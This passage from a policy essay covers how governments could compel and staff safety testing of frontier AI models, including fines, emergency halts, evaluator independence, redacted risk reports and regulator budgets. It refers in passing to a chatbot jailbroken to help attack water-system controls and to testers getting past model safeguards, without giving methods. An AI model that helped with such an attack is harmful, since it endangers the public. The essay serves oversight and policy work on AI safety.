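Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the preliminary findings arrived on March 1, the reply would be due around March 22 at the earliest. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, which could take a long time. Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, led to a fine in the first year.

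The Commission can act much sooner through interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. These measures require an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. They also require a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. In the water company case, the Commission could probably argue that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks, but it would have to make that argument while the chatbot was still on sale.

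### What the public gets to read

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether company staff should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

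*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts.

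New firms make mistakes, so Anthropic has a plausible reason to check their work. A right to correct errors would be enough for that. A right to approve the report goes much further, and it applies to the firms that would be hurt most by losing a client.

A public report on the water company test shouldn't include the prompts that worked. Keeping trade secrets private also matters for safety if publishing them would help less careful developers catch up. But one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

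On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding material from the public but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a parliamentary committee.

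Byrne's distinction seems right, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A regulator has an even stronger claim than a committee to see the evidence, because it may have to act on it. The July FRONTIER Act would give the regulator and the attorney general the unredacted report on request. The public version could omit information only where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy and similar interests, and it would have to describe and justify the cuts. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the regulator would have 30 days to review it.

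A summary can also mislead without any redactions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

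The July bill leaves the public summary of a verifier's report to the developer. It would be better to have the verifier write the summary and let the developer check it only for secrets and factual errors.

### Who can show that the benefits are greater

Under the July bill's standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, so applying it requires estimating both. Verifiers don't specialize in forecasting benefits, and developers are no better placed to do it. A developer can forecast sales, but sales don't measure what the public gains, and the developer has an incentive to overestimate the benefits.

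Suppose the chatbot is worth $500 million to the public, and an attack on several water systems would cost $100 billion. The chatbot passes if the chance that it leads to such an attack is below 0.5%. But tests can't reliably measure chances that small, so the result would depend mostly on the verifier's assumptions. A verifier could pass or fail the same chatbot without making an obvious mistake.

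The standard also treats each model separately, so 20 models that each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster could all pass if their benefits were large enough. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. The people exposed to these risks may also get none of the benefits.

A fixed limit doesn't require a forecast. For example, a law could forbid the sale of a chatbot if three qualified testers, given ten working days, can get it to help with an attack on a water system. Testers can check whether a chatbot meets this limit, and the limit would be the same however profitable the chatbot is.

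A legal limit has to be set in the right place, because a model can cross it without being very dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A law that banned every model beyond that threshold might have banned a low-risk one. Measurements can also be disputed. If the legal limit were a doubling of research speed, an uncertain estimate of a 1.97-fold increase wouldn't show whether a developer had crossed it.

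Crossing an early-warning limit should therefore lead to another test or stronger safeguards, not an automatic ban. For a demonstrated failure like the one in the water company case, a fixed limit that triggers a ban seems better than the bill's standard. Weighing benefits is more useful for milder risks, or when hospitals already depend on a model that the regulator wants to withdraw.

### What a fine deters

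The July bill's ordinary fine is at most $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Suppose a developer hides records from its verifier for 90 days because they would delay a launch worth $50 million. It would owe up to $90 million if caught. If it cares only about money, the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of getting caught is above about 56% (50/90). Verifiers probably won't find well-hidden records that often.

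The table compares this with other maximum fines, for a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales and the same $50 million to gain.

| Maximum fine | Amount for a 90-day violation | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $90 million | 56% |
| EU, 3% of yearly turnover | $600 million | 8% |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order | $900 million | 6% |

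Actual fines could be much lower than these maximums. If courts usually imposed half of the bill's ordinary fine, the developer would owe $45 million, and hiding the records would be profitable even if it always got caught. But a developer that broke several duties could owe several fines, and it might also lose customers.

If this developer openly refused an as-needed assessment, the regulator would notice immediately and a fine would be close to certain. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. But the developer takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford a fine of $1 million a day while its lawyers argued the case.

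Congress could raise the fine or tie it to revenue, as the EU does. The regulator could also try to catch more violations, perhaps through random inspections and protection for whistleblowers. With a $90 million fine, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% would change this developer's decision.

### Emergency halts and mistakes

An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, as Hadfield described it in the Washington Examiner, let an attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. The July bill lets the Secretary of Commerce act first and brings in a judge later. This is faster in an emergency, but it makes a wrongful halt more likely.

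The Secretary would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A working attack on water pumps might qualify. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there were no time for that, the order could take effect immediately.

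The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order could replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Anyone who willfully broke an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

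A federal court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. But unless a final order followed, a court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, a judge might never consider whether it had been justified. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar halt could easily begin and end without a court ruling.

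If all of the developer's $20 billion in annual sales came from the halted model, a wrongful 45-day halt would cost it about $2.5 billion, and the bill offers no compensation. Its customers would be harmed too. The threat of a halt would therefore give the developer a much stronger incentive to repair its filter than a $1 million daily fine, but a wrongful halt would also do far more damage than a wrongful fine.

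The best argument for delaying court review is that a judge might suspend a justified order just before an attack. Congress could prevent that by letting a court hear the case within, say, ten days while the order stays in force. The EU has a different weakness, which is that developers can challenge an interim measure in court, but the Commission's regulation sets no end date for it.

A fair appeal also requires published criteria, because a developer can hardly show that officials misapplied a rule it has never seen. Semafor reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued the Trump administration to make it disclose its unpublished framework for reviewing AI models and the legal authority behind it.

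The July bill also lets the Secretary limit an order to particular uses, users or missing safeguards. In the water company case, the order could stop the chatbot from helping with industrial control software and leave everything else running. The Secretary would have to state in advance what would end the order, and answer within 14 days any request to lift it. A sensible condition would be that the original testers try again for ten working days and fail.

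## Building the capacity: staff, money and computing

Lifting the halt in the water company case requires the original testers for another ten working days. If they are busy with another order, customers will wait for a chatbot that may already be safe. A government therefore has to pay for people and equipment before it knows which tests will need them.

### What a regulator needs before its first order

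A regulator first needs staff with a mix of skills. Engineers can run the model and build tools around it, but they may not know how a water company controls its pumps or which step in growing a pathogen is hardest. The regulator therefore also needs specialists in biology and in attacking computer networks. It needs lawyers to draft orders, apply for warrants and defend decisions in court. CAISI, the American testing center, asked for 34 new positions for 2027, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior cyber offense specialists but no lawyers. That may suit a center that tests by agreement, but a regulator that compels tests would soon face legal challenges.

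Computing is often cheaper than staff. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the hardened British network would come to about $2,000. The evaluators' time can easily cost over a hundred times as much. But a long investigation can use far more computing, as METR's did at OpenAI, so the regulator needs money in reserve or a rule requiring the developer to pay.

Secure facilities take longer to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing. It estimates that this would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. A regulator could start with much less by doing its most sensitive work on developers' premises, but it would still need its own place to store dangerous results and tests it doesn't want developers to see.

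Those secret tests need regular replacement, so a regulator should probably budget for building new ones every year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work in May 2026, expects that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for hacking tests, since two models beat Britain's hardest test network the first time they tried it.

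A regulator also has to prepare for urgent orders. If it starts looking for an outside expert, such as a biologist, only after an incident, hiring one may take a month. Contracts and security checks should therefore be completed beforehand, and someone has to be on call.

### What governments spend now

The table compares the main testing bodies with an established safety regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

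| Body | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | About $15 million | Part of the 93 positions for all AI work at its parent agency, NIST |
| CAISI, requested for 2027 | $27 million | 34 more positions |
| CAISI under the Great American AI Act draft | $100 million authorized | Not fixed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Almost six times CAISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | A small unit for the most capable models |
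| NRC, fiscal 2025 | About $940 million | About 2,800 |

CAISI's $15 million is a $10 million appropriation plus $5 million, half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, and implies a budget of a little under $90 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget.

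The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a useful comparison for the cost of a full regulator, but its size is a poor target for an AI agency. The NRC licenses and inspects more than 90 power reactors and oversees nuclear fuel, waste and medical uses of radioactive material. An AI regulator overseeing eight developers wouldn't need the NRC's 2,800 staff. But it would need more than a testing laboratory, because a full regulator like the NRC also writes rules, inspects sites and enforces the law.

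Under NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, about $11 million of CAISI's extra $16 million would go to rapid testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. Only about a third of the increase would go to pay and benefits, with the rest going to items such as research contracts and equipment. The center would aim to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029. It can carry out many more evaluations than it publishes, so these targets don't measure its full capacity.

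Even the modest publication target looks doubtful. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, and ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Congress has considered giving the center more money. In June, a House science panel advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A House rule capped the amount at $20 million, according to Transformer, so supporters couldn't raise it toward the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft. Sexton also wants at least $100 million a year. An authorization only permits Congress to provide the money, so the center can't hire anyone with it until Congress also passes an appropriation.

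IFP estimated that CAISI could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards for $26 million a year. For $84 million a year, it could do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, including work on international standards and intelligence about foreign AI. A regulator wouldn't need all of that to order tests, so the power to order them could cost less than $84 million. But neither estimate includes the cost of compelling a company to comply if it refuses.

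### How many evaluators the power would take

Suppose the law covers 8 developers, each makes 4 major releases a year, and each test takes 6 evaluators 6 weeks, or 36 person-weeks. Testing all 32 releases would take 1,152 person-weeks a year, the work of about 26 full-time staff if each works 44 weeks. Testing one release in four would take 288 person-weeks, the work of about 6.5 staff.

The smaller figure is misleading, because a regulator can't choose when warnings arrive. If three orders fall in the same six weeks, it needs 18 evaluators at once.

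Eight tests would keep a team of six busy for 48 weeks of the year. If the orders arrived at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 36 weeks in the long run, because the team would have so little spare time to catch up. A second team would cut the average wait to under a week. The regulator would need five teams to test every release with an average wait of about a week. As-needed testing would therefore reduce the work by three-quarters, but the number of evaluators by only 60%, from 30 to 12.

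In practice, orders for outside tests are likely to come in clusters, because one new jailbreak may work on several companies' models and developers often release models in response to one another. That is a good reason to have a third team available, even if its members normally do other work.

The totals change a lot with the assumptions.

| What changes | Full-time staff to test every release | Full-time staff to test one in four | Evaluators for three orders at once |
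|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 6.5 | 18 |
| A narrow test takes 3 people 2 weeks | 4.4 | 1.1 | 9 |
| A test takes 12 weeks | 52 | 13 | 18 |
| A test takes 10 people | 44 | 11 | 30 |
| Each developer makes 6 releases | 39 | 10 | 18 |

The narrow test shows the value of a precise order. A regulator that only asks whether a fix works can handle three such orders with half the people. Longer tests don't change the last column, but they make orders more likely to overlap.

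These figures cover only the evaluators. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, or roughly $450,000 with its allowances for other overhead, contractors and computing. At that rate, each six-week test costs about $370,000, and 18 permanent evaluators cost about $8 million a year. The $8 million is over half of CAISI's current budget, but only 8% of the $100 million in the draft bill.

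Eight tests would take up only 36% of the working time of 18 evaluators. They could spend the rest building new tests, repeating a sample of private verifiers' work, and sorting through incident reports. The regulator would have to plan this work so that the evaluators could drop it at short notice.

### Paying for the reserve

Fees on developers could cover the cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must already recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If eight AI developers split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $12.5 million a year, or about 0.06% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales. A startup would find that much harder to pay, so the fee should rise with revenue.

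A yearly fee suits as-needed testing better than a charge for each test, because the regulator has to pay its reserve even in years with few tests, and a charge per test would reward it for ordering more. But the law has to guarantee that the fees reach the regulator. If Congress can withhold them each year, a developer with allies in Congress could still weaken the agency.

IFP suggests creating a NIST Foundation through which companies and charities could support fellowships and partnerships, but says CAISI would still need public money for its core work. That division makes sense because voluntary gifts from developers would create the conflicts of interest that a compulsory fee is meant to reduce. NIST could also shift money from its other work, but the administration's 2027 request would already cut the agency's budget from about $1.8 billion to $854 million.

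### Recruiting people who could work for the developers

The new CAISI scientists and engineers would earn about $144,000 to $169,000. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal pay scales top out at around $250,000, a fraction of what even an average AI specialist can earn in industry. It also describes federal hiring as slow. NIST's budget allows for some delay by counting the 34 new positions as 25 full-time staff in the first year.

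Paying each of 18 evaluators an extra $300,000 a year would cost an affordable $5.4 million a year. IFP notes that NIST can already use special pay categories for senior scientists, so part of the problem is a reluctance to use them widely. Other officials may resent an evaluator who earns more than their director, but that resentment is easier to manage than an agency's inability to test AI systems.

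Hiring rules, as well as pay, make recruitment difficult. NIST requires the center's employees to be US citizens and to work in person, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. Citizenship may be necessary for classified work, but requiring it rules out many AI researchers. Uncertain leadership must make recruitment harder too. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The center still had no permanent leader in November. Someone considering a large pay cut may want assurance that the agency will still exist in two years, and a statute could help provide it.

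Secondments, in which people move temporarily from another employer, can fill some gaps more quickly. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and work with nonprofits, as well as ordinary federal jobs. Other agencies can also lend staff. Borrowing is a good way to get a biologist for six weeks, since few regulators need one all year. But the lender may want its people back during an emergency, when the regulator needs them too. IFP considers such arrangements too piecemeal even for its smaller version of CAISI.

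### Experts on call and tests shared between countries

The European Union's scientific panel, one source of Article 92 evaluators, is a model for a standing list. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel can have up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Qualified applicants who are not selected go on a reserve list. The Commission pays experts for the tasks that the AI Office requests.

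A panel of 60 experts provides fewer than ten working teams of six, because it has to cover many fields, its members have other jobs, and national authorities can also ask for their help. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or three closely associated countries. That leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including the United States and Britain, which have much of the experience in testing frontier models. Under the regulation, experts must meet the panel's deadlines but don't have to keep any weeks free.

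A regulator could pay for that availability. Paying 12 outside evaluators a tenth of a full-time employee's cost to be ready within five working days would cost about $540,000 a year, plus fees for any work they did, compared with $5.4 million to employ them. A permanent team of six with 12 people on call could handle three orders at once for much less than 18 permanent staff. The regulator should hold unannounced drills to check that evaluators are available at short notice, since they can easily promise to be when few orders are being issued.

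Countries can also share the work. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have agreed to share research and testing, and Christoph describes an international network, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, that is developing common methods. Sharing tests would probably save the most, since a hardened network that takes five months to build can serve several governments. The weaker partner also gains experience. Here that appears to be CAISI, since Transformer notes that developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

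Sharing between governments works less well under a compulsory order, because a developer forced to show its secrets to one government hasn't agreed to show them to another. The law therefore has to state what officials can pass on and how the recipient must protect it. Relying on one partner is also risky, as the British institute's pause in hacking tests showed. Two institutes with different tests and separate facilities could each continue testing if the other stopped.

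### The supply of private evaluators

Licensed private firms could provide extra teams without a larger public payroll, if enough qualified firms existed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees, but independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market. Providers also report trouble finding people with the full range of skills. The quality of their services is unclear, and the government cites research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

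Most of these people probably couldn't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Breaking into a simulated power station requires different skills from checking a bank's lending program. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's small staff. A regulator should therefore count the available people by specialty, since a national total is little help in judging whether it could find three hacking experts next week.

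The British government wants to turn AI assurance into a profession, with a consortium to lead the work. In its first year, the consortium is to develop a voluntary code of ethics. It will also help draw up a list of the skills assurers need and map the information they need from clients. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. A separate £11 million fund is meant to support new assurance methods for highly capable AI. The government says it may be premature to set up a regulated professional body, and thinks the market isn't mature enough for official accreditation of firms.

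For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. The interviewees disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should certify it. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialties and warn that certification won't solve every problem. A single certificate could easily qualify someone to audit a company's paperwork without showing that they can get past a model's safeguards. A regulator that needs evaluators before a profession exists can give candidates a practical test instead.

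### Whether the power should wait

One objection is that a government should build this capacity before it takes the power to order tests, because an unprepared regulator might ask the wrong question, leak a developer's secrets, or keep a company waiting for a test that never starts. Early mistakes could also discredit the idea of required testing. The opposing view is that capacity comes after the power, because legislators don't fund a job that nobody has to do and firms don't train evaluators when they have no customers.

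Groves and colleagues found some support for the second view. Their interviewees said regulation was a significant driver of professional assurance, although market demand could also create it. The fifteen interviewees work in or around assurance, so they may overestimate the benefits of requiring it, but their explanation is plausible. A firm can hardly justify hiring a full-time expert in pathogen tests if its only possible client is a developer that might decline its services.

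Britain built a larger and more productive institute than the EU's AI Office without giving it any power to compel developers, so capacity can come before legal power. The EU took the opposite approach and gave its office strong powers first, but Christoph warned in May that the office was significantly under-resourced. He cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The need for such a recommendation suggests that legal power doesn't automatically bring capacity.

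The American case shows that evaluators need authority as well as skill. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of Washington's strongest technical staff, but that its tests of Fable seem to have had little influence on the June order. More money alone would have improved the tests, but officials could still have ignored them.

Lawmakers can start both at once and limit the power to what the regulator can do. In the first year, the regulator might order only narrow tests of reported failures, using one permanent team, a few lawyers and experts on call. An order could lapse if testing hasn't begun within, say, 20 working days, unless the developer caused the delay. The regulator could take on broader investigations once it had three teams that had passed a drill. Some dangers would go untested in the meantime, but a regulator with six good evaluators could already have checked Amazon's report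 about Fable.
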